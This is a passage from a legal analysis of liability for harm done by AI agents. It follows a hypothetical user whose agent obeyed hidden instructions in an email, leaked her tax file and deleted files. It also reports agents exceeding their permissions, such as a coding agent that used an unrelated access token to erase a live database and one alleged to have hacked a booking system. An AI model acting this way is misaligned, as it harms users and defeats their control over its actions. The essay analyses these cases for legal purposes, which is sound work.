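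Model providers must document how they trained and tested a model and give information to firms that build on it. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Those that sign the voluntary code of practice must examine four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. All four are far larger in scale than harm to a single user, such as the theft of a tax file.

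Most duties for system providers and deployers apply only to high-risk systems, such as those intended for recruitment or education. Providers must make these systems robust and secure, and design them so that people can oversee them. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, check input data, keep logs, monitor the system, and suspend it if risks appear.

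*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft European Commission guidelines that would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly rules out high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggested such uses. An assistant for mail and files could therefore count as high-risk, even though it does not obviously belong in that category.

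Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these roles fit agents poorly. Before a system is sold, the Act classifies it by its intended use, but an agent's dangers depend on the tools and permissions it receives later. The firms that supply those tools are neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act leaves most of their duties to contracts. A provider may also have to manage risks without the information or technical access it needs.

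Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which Microsoft helped to fund, find a similar mismatch. Model developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, and customers may never learn of those weaknesses. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility on the organisation that uses the agent, but extend some to developers and integrators according to what each knew and could prevent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

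These criticisms are based on the text of the Act, since the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They are persuasive about preventing harm, especially on the gap for tool suppliers, but they matter less for compensation, because a user who relies on joint and several liability doesn't have to work out how the companies should have divided the duties.

The Act can still help an injured user indirectly, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume a defect under the Product Liability Directive. But in June 2026 the EU adopted an amendment that postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so users must wait until then to base that presumption on a breach of those duties.

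### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices. It may be more useful than the AI Act for an ordinary assistant because it doesn't depend on a high-risk label. It covers an agent that Ana installs on her computer, along with the remote processing the agent needs, but it may not cover a service that runs only on a website.

Manufacturers must take due care that third-party components, including open-source ones, don't weaken the product's security. They must also sell products with secure default settings, limit the openings an attacker could use, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. The duty to check components covers what the manufacturer builds in, not a skill the user adds, so the rule on secure defaults is more promising for Ana.

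Developers who publish open-source software non-commercially have no manufacturer's duties. The Act gives lighter duties to "stewards", organisations that provide sustained support for open-source software meant for commercial use. The foundation that now maintains MCP could be a steward. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but they can't be fined.

| Law | Duties | Apply from |
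|---|---|---|
| AI Act | General-purpose models | 2 August 2025; Commission can fine since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act | High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act | High-risk AI in products already under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Most other duties, including component checks | 11 December 2027 |

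### Who answers for the leaked tax file

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives the example of a company that analyses customer surveys on another company's instructions. The roles are clear in that example, but with an AI agent they depend on whose data is involved and what each party decides.

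Ana decides to keep records about her clients for her business, so she is the controller of that data. The deployer is then probably her processor, and the model developer a further processor working for the deployer. The deployer needs Ana's authorisation to bring in the model developer and remains fully liable to her for the developer's data protection failures. For Ana's own tax file, the deployer may well be a controller itself, particularly if it uses her files to improve its products.

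The agent can't fill either role. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the controller's instrument, and notes that this determines who is liable for the processing but not whether an action was authorised, proportionate or reversible. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing an autonomous agent is itself a decision about how to process data, so a controller can't blame the agent's autonomy. The Dutch tax authority tried a similar defence after an automated scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. The data protection regulator rejected its claim that no human had decided to discriminate.

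Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers financial or non-financial damage from a breach of the regulation can claim compensation. A controller involved in the processing is liable unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the damage. A processor is liable if it broke the duties that the GDPR places on processors or ignored the controller's instructions. Both must keep data secure, so Ana's claim depends less on which role the deployer has. If the deployer and the model developer are both responsible for the same damage, she can claim the full amount from either.

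A leak does not prove that security was inadequate. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), which followed a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that the agency still had to prove that its precautions were appropriate. The court added that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. Ana also lost 5,000 euros to fraud, but to recover that money she must prove that the fraud came from this leak.

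### Guidance from regulators, and the law in Britain

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), holds organisations responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems. The ICO's *Tech futures* report lists several new risks of agents, including the difficulty of telling controllers from processors. It also says that an agent's design affects how the law applies, and warns against connecting agents to databases they don't need or leaving out ways to monitor and stop them. A court could use that advice to judge a product like the one Ana bought.

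The Dutch authority was stricter about open-source agents. In February 2026 it issued a formal warning against OpenClaw and similar systems, citing data breaches and account takeovers, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse*. The warning matters most to people who run such an agent themselves, since they may have no company to sue. It could also count against a user who ignored it.

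UK data protection law still closely follows the GDPR, including its right to compensation. The law firm Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI* notes that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some limits on automated decisions, but this makes little difference when a file is leaked. The two systems differ on product liability. Great Britain keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the EU's old directive, leaves the status of software uncertain and does not mention lost data. A user in London would therefore struggle to claim for deleted photos without proving carelessness or a breach of contract. A user in Belfast should be better off, because Northern Ireland has to implement the new Directive, as the law firm CMS's *Transposition Time* explains. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act.

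### Ana's three losses in an EU court

Suppose Ana lives in Croatia, which has finished its national law, and a court again reduces her claims by 30% for her own fault. National law governs any such reduction of the GDPR claim.

The Product Liability Directive excludes Ana's client records, and the GDPR more clearly protects the clients described in them than the business that keeps them. That leaves Ana with her contract and national fault rules, under which the cap may be enforceable. EU rules on unfair terms could remove the cap if she counts as a consumer. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a person whose contract serves both private and business purposes can be a consumer if the business purpose does not predominate, but it probably does for a designer whose agent writes invoices.

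| Loss | Main legal route | Ana recovers | Ana bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, 2,000 | Product Liability Directive | 1,400 | 600 |
| Client records, 3,000 | Contract and national fault rules | 120 if the cap holds, 2,100 if not | 2,880 or 900 |
| Identity fraud, 5,000 | GDPR | 3,500 | 1,500 |
| Total, 10,000 | | 5,020 or 7,000 | 4,980 or 3,000 |

Even the lower total is about 40 times what she would probably recover in California. To recover that much, she would have to win both of the stronger claims, and the court would have to accept her valuation of the photos. She would also have to pay for a technical case. Consumer organisations can bring joint actions under both laws, which would help if the same flaw had hurt many users.

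The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered claims that depend on fault, like the one for the client records. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. It would not have imposed strict liability or removed contractual caps. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

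Calls to revive it have grown since. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps it left with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that a parliamentary debate later in October divided the centrist parties that support the Commission's president. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the AI Act gives injured people no right to sue, so Kokalari's reply does not answer the demand for compensation. The Product Liability Directive would have been a better answer, since it already treats software much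 as it treats the charger, but it would not have covered Ana's client records.

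## The case for holding the model developer responsible

A European court could make the company that trained Ana's model compensate her for her lost photos if a defect in the model contributed to the loss. Some scholars would go further and make developers the main source of compensation when agents cause harm. They argue that the developer controls how the model behaves, that one improvement to the model protects every product built on it, that the developer knows most about how often the model fails, and that it can spread the cost of failures over all its customers. These claims are strongest when one company both trains the model and sells the agent. All four are weaker in Ana's case because the agent's seller used another company's model.

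### Four reasons to start with the developer

A deployer that rents a model can filter its inputs and block its commands, but usually can't retrain it. Whether a model obeys a hidden instruction it reads depends largely on its training. Without a rule that ties liability to control, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. In Ana's case, that operator is Ana, who clicked "always allow". *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone" and argues for placing liability on the party best able to control the risk beforehand.

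Scale can change which precaution is cheapest. In the earlier invented example, extra training cost 30 euros per user and a sandbox cost 20, which made the deployer the cheapest cost avoider. If the training is a single expense of 30 million euros for a model with a million users, growth to ten million users would cut its cost to 3 euros each. The sandbox would still cost 20 euros per user if every deployer had to build and run its own. The training would then be worth buying even for users who already have a sandbox, because it would still prevent 25 euros of expected loss per user. But this calculation assumes that the training halves the danger.

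Developers also test their models before release and see failures across many customers. *Operational Agency* (2026) would treat a developer as knowing about any risk that its own assessments or the system's logs had flagged. *AI Agents & Liability* (Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) proposes using published research to identify which harms developers should foresee and which precautions they can reasonably take. This knowledge is mostly about the model, though. A developer can test how often its model follows hidden instructions, but the test can't show how often this costs a customer money, because that depends on files and permissions the developer never sees. The deployer often has the better record of what happened. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that courts should not treat missing evidence as neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging, and in Ana's case that would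 count against the deployer first.

The argument about cost is older than AI. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court wrote that a manufacturer can insure against such injuries and pass the cost on to the public. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, extends that reasoning to most companies that train or deploy AI. In the invented example, full compensation would add 100 euros a year, or about 8 euros a month, to the price. Many people would accept that on a 20-euro subscription if the alternative was bearing a loss like Ana's alone. But a deployer can raise its prices too, so the argument favours holding the model developer responsible only if the deployer is too small to survive a flaw that hits thousands of customers at once. A flat surcharge also makes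 someone who lets an agent read only their calendar subsidise someone who gives it access to everything.

### Herbosch's version

Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, has worked out the argument most fully in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025). He asks which rule would give each party a reason to take every precaution worth its cost, and concludes that developers should be strictly liable, with their liability reduced when the person relying on the agent was in a good position to judge the risk.

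Herbosch uses "developer" for everyone up the supply chain, including the firm that builds the agent. A "deployer" is whoever chooses to rely on the AI, such as a doctor who uses it to read scans or a client who uses it in place of a lawyer. Under these definitions, Ana is the deployer, and the developer is the company that sold her the agent together with the company that trained the model.

Herbosch starts from a market in which buyers know all of an agent's risks. They would choose the safer product and use it with suitable care, so developers would compete on safety and the law would only have to make them disclose the risks. But real developers can't fully predict what their systems will do, so they can't fully describe the risks. Buyers then can't tell which agent is safer, and competition stops rewarding safety. Liability has to provide the missing incentive, and he thinks the case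 for strict liability gets stronger as systems become more complex.

*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025) calls the developer the "least cost avoider", a slightly different name for Calabresi's "cheapest cost avoider". The developer chooses the training data, the amount of training, the model's design and the safeguards. Because the system is opaque, hardly anyone else can find or repair its defects.

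The user's share of responsibility grows with their ability to judge the risk. A doctor who knows a diagnostic tool's error rate and relies on it anyway should answer for the result under a standard close to strict liability. A passenger in a self-driving car can't make an informed choice about the thousands of situations the car may meet, so Herbosch would expect less of them. He would also relax the standard somewhat for people who supervise routine tasks, because their attention fades and they start to ignore warnings when they see too many. Ana's choice of "always allow" is a fair example of both problems.

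Herbosch makes another exception for systems that greatly benefit people other than their users, such as self-driving cars that make the roads safer for everyone. He argues that society should bear part of the losses these systems cause, through compulsory insurance or subsidies. An assistant that writes Ana's invoices benefits mainly Ana, so this exception would do little to reduce the developer's share of the losses.

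American courts usually treat a model's bad outputs as design defects, for which liability is not truly strict. Herbosch suggests that flawed training data could count as a manufacturing defect instead. If the finished model is the product, then training is the process that made it, and flawed data is a defective raw material, like bad steel. He would extend this argument to inadequate training in general.

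The comparison is strained because a manufacturing defect normally sets one item apart from the rest, whereas every copy of a model has the same flaws. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that even seriously flawed behaviour counts as a manufacturing defect. The proposal also wouldn't clearly help Ana. Herbosch leaves vulnerability to hacking out of his analysis, and nothing suggests that bad data caused her model to follow instructions in a stranger's email. She could argue that its training was inadequate, but a court would then have to decide how much training is enough, and strict liability was supposed to avoid such questions of reasonable care.

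### How far the argument reaches the maker of the model

Herbosch writes that if several firms share the developer's role, the same principles should divide liability among them, but he doesn't carry out that division. For ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI supplies in full, his whole argument applies to one company. HubSpot's Breeze runs on OpenAI's models, so saying that the developer should pay doesn't identify which company should. OpenAI is the cheapest cost avoider for failures that better training would prevent, and HubSpot is the cheapest cost avoider for those that a tighter harness would prevent.

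Anat Lior told Axios that frontier labs, the companies that train the most advanced models, are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with hosts and deployers sharing it when their choices contribute to the harm. In an interview with Emily Douglas for Insurance Business, *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026), Lior said liability should be strict for now, though she acknowledged the idea isn't popular. She compared AI to a tiger, whose owner must pay if it escapes and bites someone, even if they kept it carefully. She expects the law to move towards negligence once the industry has developed its equivalent of seat belts and airbags. Lior consults for Relm, an insurer with a commercial interest in how the law treats these losses.

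Her timing makes sense while nobody has settled the standard of care. The tiger comparison is less helpful because the law holds the keeper liable. A company that trains a model and rents it out looks more like a breeder, and the keeper might be the deployer or even Ana.

Another argument for holding developers responsible is that users may not be the only ones directing their agents. In agency law, a principal gives the orders and the agent owes the principal loyalty. Ana appears to be her agent's only principal, so it seems natural to hold her responsible for its actions. However, the law professor Christina Lee argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (2025) that developers have "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over agents that supposedly act for their users. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age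 of Agentic AI*, had already used the term "shadow principals" for developers, platform providers and advertisers.

The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent whose instructions and tool settings, which the user never sees, make it favour shops that share revenue with its developer. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, no rule currently requires companies to disclose such conflicts of interest. Lee would adapt existing duties of loyalty to cover developers. This would at least weaken the terms that make users responsible for "all Actions", since the user isn't the only one instructing the agent.

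Lee defines developers as the companies that "design, build, and market" agents, so her argument, like Herbosch's, applies most directly to Ana's deployer. Also, neither company steered Ana's agent for profit, and both would have preferred it to ignore the email. Ana's complaint is that they failed to protect the agent from a stranger, which concerns care and would be awkward to present as a matter of loyalty.

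### Tools the developer never saw

A company may release a model in January, and in June a hobbyist may write a skill for it that requests access to every folder. The company couldn't have tested the model with that skill. Holding the company liable for whatever happens next seems unfair, and may also be pointless if it could have done nothing to prevent it.

Herbosch replies that negligence law requires a defendant to foresee only the category of harm, not the exact accident. He relies partly on the AI systems he had in mind doing specific tasks with predictable failures, such as misreading a scan, and he accepts that this may change as agents become more autonomous. It has already changed to some extent. Axios reports that an Australian asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Few developers would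 have predicted that incident, but breaking a rule to finish a task is a familiar type of failure, as are obeying hidden text and deleting the wrong files. Ana's loss was easy to foresee as a type of failure, too.

The developer can also decide how much to spend on training without knowing what any particular user has installed. In the invented example, training prevents an expected loss of 50 euros for a user without a sandbox and 25 euros for a user with one. If half of all users have no sandbox, the average is 37.50 euros, which justifies the cost of 30 euros per user. Training is worth its cost as long as more than a fifth of users have no sandbox, and a developer could estimate that share by asking its business customers.

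The developer should not have to anticipate everything a user might do. *Operational Agency* would require developers to design against foreseeable misuse, but would reduce their responsibility when a user's own later actions contributed to the harm. It would judge those actions against what the user knew or could have known about the system. Every developer should expect users to click through a prompt, but should be less responsible when a user disables a sandbox after a clear warning.

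### Open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. After that, the developer can't see who uses the model, fix other people's copies or stop anyone from removing its safeguards. A safer version protects only people who install it. The developer also learns less about failures, and because the model is free, it can't spread losses through the price. Lior told Douglas that open weights also make it harder to link a human decision to the harm that follows.

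The developer still decided what to release and how thoroughly to test it first. A court could hold the developer to reasonable care up to release and compare the altered model with the original. If the original also follows instructions hidden in emails, the weakness existed at release. If only the altered version does, the person who altered it bears more responsibility. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law can cover open releases, while product liability would not cover many of them because it depends on commercial sale or distribution.

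Companies could escape liability by publishing a model's weights if doing so ended all their responsibility. But if developers remained strictly liable for every copy, few could afford to give a model away, and people who run free agents at home would lose their models.

### Does liability suit general-purpose models?

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, doubts that lawsuits are a good way to govern AI. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that unrestricted tort liability is an enormous risk to the industry. Lawyers have struggled to say what careful software development requires, and he asks whether releasing a system that can do so many kinds of work can even be negligent.

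Ball prefers contracts for harms that the parties can foresee. He imagines AI systems negotiating terms for each business customer, with generous cover for a florist and less for a hospital. Companies that joined the scheme would be protected from tort claims. He also considers two compromises, in which developers would get legal protection either by accepting a central regulator or by meeting industry standards.

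Contracts work well for customers who can negotiate, but Ana's limits her compensation to about 120 dollars, and she has no contract with the model developer. Ball isn't sure that AI companies should keep the freedom from liability that software companies have had, and he asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical knowledge should bear all these risks. He would let lawmakers set minimum terms. If those terms guaranteed enough money to cover a deleted folder and a stolen tax file, they would protect Ana about as well as liability would, with less need to go to court.

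Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, thinks general-purpose models need a flexible kind of liability. Strict liability could make developers withhold useful functions, because they would pay for the harm while others enjoyed much of the benefit. Negligence requires only reasonable care and can apply to almost any use. But Ramakrishnan admits that it currently leaves a large gap, because it rarely covers purely financial loss. If a careless developer's sales agent defrauded a customer, the customer might have no one to hold liable.

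Ramakrishnan proposes two changes. Courts could require developers to take care to prevent financial or emotional harm from model behavior that would be a crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, or that violates clear expectations of safety. Courts could also let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction alone. These changes would help users more than Herbosch's treatment of training data because they directly address financial loss and the cost of proof. Liability would still have problems, and Ramakrishnan fears it may discourage developers from investigating risks.

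### What the developer would owe Ana

Under Herbosch's principles, Ana would recover most of her loss without having to prove carelessness. She learned much less from the warning "Actions may contain errors" than a doctor learns from a known error rate, and she is partly excused for switching off the approval prompts because there were so many of them. A court might therefore put her share of the fault at 10% instead of the 30% assumed earlier. She would then receive 9,000 euros. This would include most of her fraud loss, because Herbosch considers it a failing of current product liability law that it excludes purely economic harm.

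Under the strongest version of this view, Ana could collect the full 9,000 from the model developer, which would then have to seek a contribution from the deployer. The developer would object that a sandbox would have prevented the damage. Herbosch answers this kind of defence by arguing that carelessness can itself be a tort when it enables someone else's carelessness, a theory that some scholars dispute. He adds that developers should have a reason to make their systems safer rather than to design them so that other people's mistakes are easier to prove.

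The model developer has a much stronger defense if it is liable only for negligence. Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, a jury could infer carelessness from the fact that the model emailed a tax file to a stranger. The developer could still present evidence that it had trained the model against hidden instructions as well as anyone reasonably could. If the jury accepted that evidence, the developer would owe nothing, and Ana would have to seek compensation from the company that gave a model with a known weakness access to all her files.

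## The case for holding the deployer responsible

The company that sold Ana her agent chose the model, wrote the standing instructions, decided which commands needed approval and left out the sandbox, and it collects her subscription. People who would hold deployers responsible think those facts are enough to make the company answerable for what the agent does, much as an employer answers for its staff. The company can then settle with the model developer afterwards.

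### The employer analogy

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for harm its staff cause by being careless at work. If a cleaner breaks a client's vase, the client has to show that the cleaner was careless on the job, but doesn't have to show that the cleaning firm was. The usual justification is that the firm directs the work, profits from it and can insure against accidents more easily than the cleaner can pay for them.

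In *AI and Liability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as acting for "the person or organization that deploys them". A company is responsible for errors in summaries by its human writers and for contracts that its human representatives sign in its name, and he argues that the same should apply when it uses AI. If using AI excused the company, it would have a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with a cheaper system and avoid liability for mistakes.

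That point about incentives is strong whether or not an agent resembles an employee. But the analogy is imperfect, because vicarious liability makes the employer pay for a wrong the employee committed, and software can't commit a wrong in the legal sense. A court would have to ask instead whether a careful human assistant would have done what the agent did.

It is also unclear who the employer is. Schneier's main examples are companies whose agents deal with outsiders, but Ana's agent worked for Ana, who gave it tasks and access. An employer normally bears the loss when their own assistant destroys their files.

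In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority had hired out a crane with its driver, who carelessly injured someone. The hirer told the driver what to lift, and the contract described him as the hirer's servant, but the House of Lords held the harbour authority liable because it controlled how he worked the crane. Ana's deployer is in much the same position, since she tells the agent what to do and the deployer's harness controls how it does it. Schneier also seems to lean towards holding the deployer responsible. He asks whether Visa, which is building shopping agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility when an agent buys something its user didn't want, and why anyone would trust the system if Visa won't.

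### From false statements to deleted files

Schneier relies on two rulings, both about statements rather than actions. One is the Canadian chatbot case, which a small claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had told a passenger that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded him about 800 Canadian dollars. This ruling is narrower than Schneier's principle, because the airline lost for its own carelessness, whereas an employer is liable for a careless employee even if the employer took every care. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts.

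The other ruling came from a regional court in Munich on 28 May 2026. When someone searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for a scam, Google's AI-written overview answered "yes" and linked two publishing companies to dubious firms they had nothing to do with. None of the web pages it cited made that connection. LG München I (2026) treated the overview as Google's own statement because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone could influence it. The court ordered Google not to repeat the claims and set a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach.

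Google responded that its overviews are designed to reflect what is already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The order is interim and comes from a court of first instance. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the court's theory of liability unusual, and the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a still-emerging debate.

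Both decisions rejected the defence that users could have checked the answer. The Munich court added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. This reasoning applies at least as well to agents. An assistant whose every action needs checking saves little work, and checking after a deletion doesn't restore the folder. The same reasoning counts against contract terms that make users responsible for "all Actions".

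Other parts of the rulings are harder to apply to Ana. The Canadian passenger could recover a purely financial loss because courts make an exception for careless statements that people rely on, but Ana did not rely on a statement. The Munich court awarded no damages. It could issue its order without finding Google at fault, but German law normally requires fault for compensation under the same provisions.

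Google both trained the AI and ran the search page, so the court didn't have to choose between developer and deployer. Ana's deployer rents its model and could truthfully say that it isn't the only party with influence over the model. But the hidden text in the email did no damage until the agent acted on it, and the deployer had decided what the agent could do without asking. It would therefore be a weak defence to argue that the Munich court objected to claims that went beyond the sources, while Ana's agent followed the instructions in the email exactly.

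### Who gave the instruction?

On 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, told a Reuters event that AI agents are tools. When a tool does what someone told it to do, he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Ferguson also resisted describing agents as actors that "break loose". He said that companies had sometimes described their systems as beyond human control, but audit trails later showed the systems carrying out instructions someone had given them. California's AB 316 rests on a similar idea.

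It isn't clear whom Ferguson had in mind. Hennis reports that Reuters took him to mean the developers who instruct agents. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) instead applied his remarks to businesses that use agents. His record fits either reading. In 2024 he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he thought the agency should not penalise a toolmaker for what others might do with the tool. The FTC withdrew that order once Ferguson was in charge, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *A view from DC*. But days after his remarks, news reports confirmed that the FTC was formally investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, over incidents that included agents operating outside their test environments.

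Conference remarks are not binding rules, and a user can't sue under the FTC Act. But Zweifel-Keegan expects Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails to push companies into logging who authorised a task, which permissions the agent had and which limits applied. Ana might benefit indirectly, because she would need that record to prove her case.

Ferguson's principle works well when a person tells an agent to do something harmful and the agent does it. In Ana's case, three parties put instructions into the model's input. The deployer wrote the standing instructions, Ana asked the agent to handle her mail, and a stranger wrote the hidden text. Only the stranger asked for the tax file and the deletion. Taken literally, the principle makes the stranger responsible, which is fair, but Ana can't get compensation because she can't find the stranger.

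Sometimes nobody gives a harmful instruction. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A Cursor coding agent running a Claude model was working in a test environment when it had trouble with a credential. In a file unrelated to the task, it found an access token for the company's cloud account and used it to erase the storage that held the live database. An audit trail would show someone requesting ordinary work, followed by steps that the agent chose.

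Despite his paper's title, Hennis settles on a more useful rule, that each party is liable for what it controls. He imagines a sales team that gives an agent permission to edit customer records and asks it to merge duplicates. The agent merges the records of two different customers. Hennis would hold the developer responsible for any fault in the merging logic, and the sales team for giving an untested instruction and granting access without a review step.

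Judged by control, the deployer is more clearly responsible in Ana's case. Anyone can write anything in an email, but her deployer decided that one click could remove the approval step from every later deletion. The employer analogy supports the same conclusion. A competent human assistant would not send a client's tax file to a stranger who requested it by letter, and if an assistant did, the assistant's employer would be responsible.

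### No-fault liability for whoever runs the model

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would make anyone who deploys a model liable for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves. This would avoid questions about instructions and carelessness. Where intent is legally relevant, a court would consider whether the AI had it. The proposal responds to an incident in which an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

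The post argues that safety rules work best when they make the party most able to prevent the harm fully responsible for it, because that party then spends its money on reducing harm instead of on procedures that make it look blameless. A commenter adds that a negligence rule can discourage companies from investigating dangers, because their own findings could be used as evidence against them. No-fault liability avoids this problem, and Ramakrishnan's worry about discouraging research suggests that this advantage matters.

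Much of the criticism under the post concerns its plan to cover criminal as well as civil liability. One commenter argues that the owner of a dog that bites someone should pay for the stitches, but should not be treated as having bitten the victim. This is not an objection to making deployers compensate users. Another commenter's warning is more serious for users, because it concerns whether they would be paid. Companies could move their riskiest models into shell companies, which would be liable for the harm but have little money to pay for it.

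The post's examples also show that deploying a model means running it. Anthropic would remain responsible for Claude when running it on Google's hardware. Google would be responsible if it ran Kimi, another company's model, and a private person would be responsible for a DeepSeek model running at home. Ana's deployer doesn't run a model. It sends text to the model developer's servers and gets text back. On the most natural reading, the proposal would therefore make the model developer pay, not the company that left out the sandbox. That company was the cheapest cost avoider in the earlier invented example, so the proposal would have to cover whoever operates the harness to be consistent with the reasoning behind it.

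### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on who should be responsible for addressing 24 kinds of AI risk. In this Delphi survey, which ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could change their answers. They scored seven kinds of party from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible), but only for risks they knew about. Of the experts, 106 listed privacy as an area of expertise.

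The panel as a whole does not support holding the deployer primarily responsible. For nearly all 24 risks, its median responsibility score was 4 or 5 both for developers of general-purpose models and for governments, regulators and standards bodies. It gave deployers moderate to high responsibility for many risks, and users moderate responsibility at most.

The best argument for holding the deployer responsible comes from one anonymous expert, who wrote from experience on the deployer's side and ranked deployers as most responsible for privacy leaks. The deployer chooses the model supplier and negotiates its terms. It also decides what data to collect, what to remove before the model sees it, who has access and how long to keep the logs. Only the deployer has a direct, continuing relationship with users, and it makes the promises about their data. The model supplier usually knows little about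 what the data is for or what users agreed to.

Two comments on security support this expert. One says that the panel was wrong to hold model developers primarily responsible, because the weakness lies in the whole system and no system can be expected to secure itself. The other points out that models process every prompt the same way, whoever wrote it, so protection has to come from safeguards outside the model, which are themselves prone to error.

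These reasons are more useful for Ana's case than the panel's scores. The privacy category combined leaks like hers with models' memorisation of personal data during training, which is mainly the developer's problem. Each score also combined a party's obligation to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm, none of which is a duty to pay. Saeri and colleagues say that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so more data would not settle it.

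### Small firms and people at home

Even a deployer with five employees and no way to see inside the model it rents can limit the harm the model does, which weakens the case for excusing it from liability. It can restrict which folders the model opens and which commands it runs, much as a cleaning firm decides which keys to give a cleaner. It can also test the model's behaviour and perhaps change suppliers. But it can't repair the model, so it would have to pay for failures that no reasonable safeguard could contain, unless its contract or the law let it recover the money from the developer.

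The harder problem is that the deployer may be unable to pay. Suppose it has 1,000 subscribers who each pay 20 euros a month, for annual revenue of 240,000 euros. If one malicious email reaches 50 of them and each loses 10,000 euros, as Ana did, the deployer owes 500,000 euros, more than two years' revenue. It would probably go bankrupt, and its users would have good claims against a company with no money to pay them.

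The rule may provide nothing for someone who runs OpenClaw at home. That person chooses the model, sets its access and suffers the loss, so the deployer who must pay is also the victim. The no-fault proposal favors more leniency for individuals, but that helps only people who have harmed someone else.

Anysphere built Cursor, and PocketOS put the Cursor agent to work in its own systems, so both are deployers in an ordinary sense of the word. Anysphere controlled the harness and PocketOS controlled where it kept its access tokens, so a rule that assigns responsibility according to control would probably divide the loss between them.

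### What the deployer would owe Ana

Ana's case is easier because the company that built her agent also sold it to her as a finished service. Under the employer analogy, she would only have to show that a careful assistant would not have obeyed the email, not that leaving out the sandbox was careless.

Ana's click on "always allow" would do little to reduce the deployer's liability, because the deployer designed that option. Similarly, giving a cleaning firm a key doesn't excuse what the cleaner breaks. The missing backup matters only for the folder. If a court reduced the 5,000-euro claim for the folder by 30% and left the identity fraud claim intact, Ana would receive 8,500 euros. The deployer could then try to recover part of that sum from the model developer.

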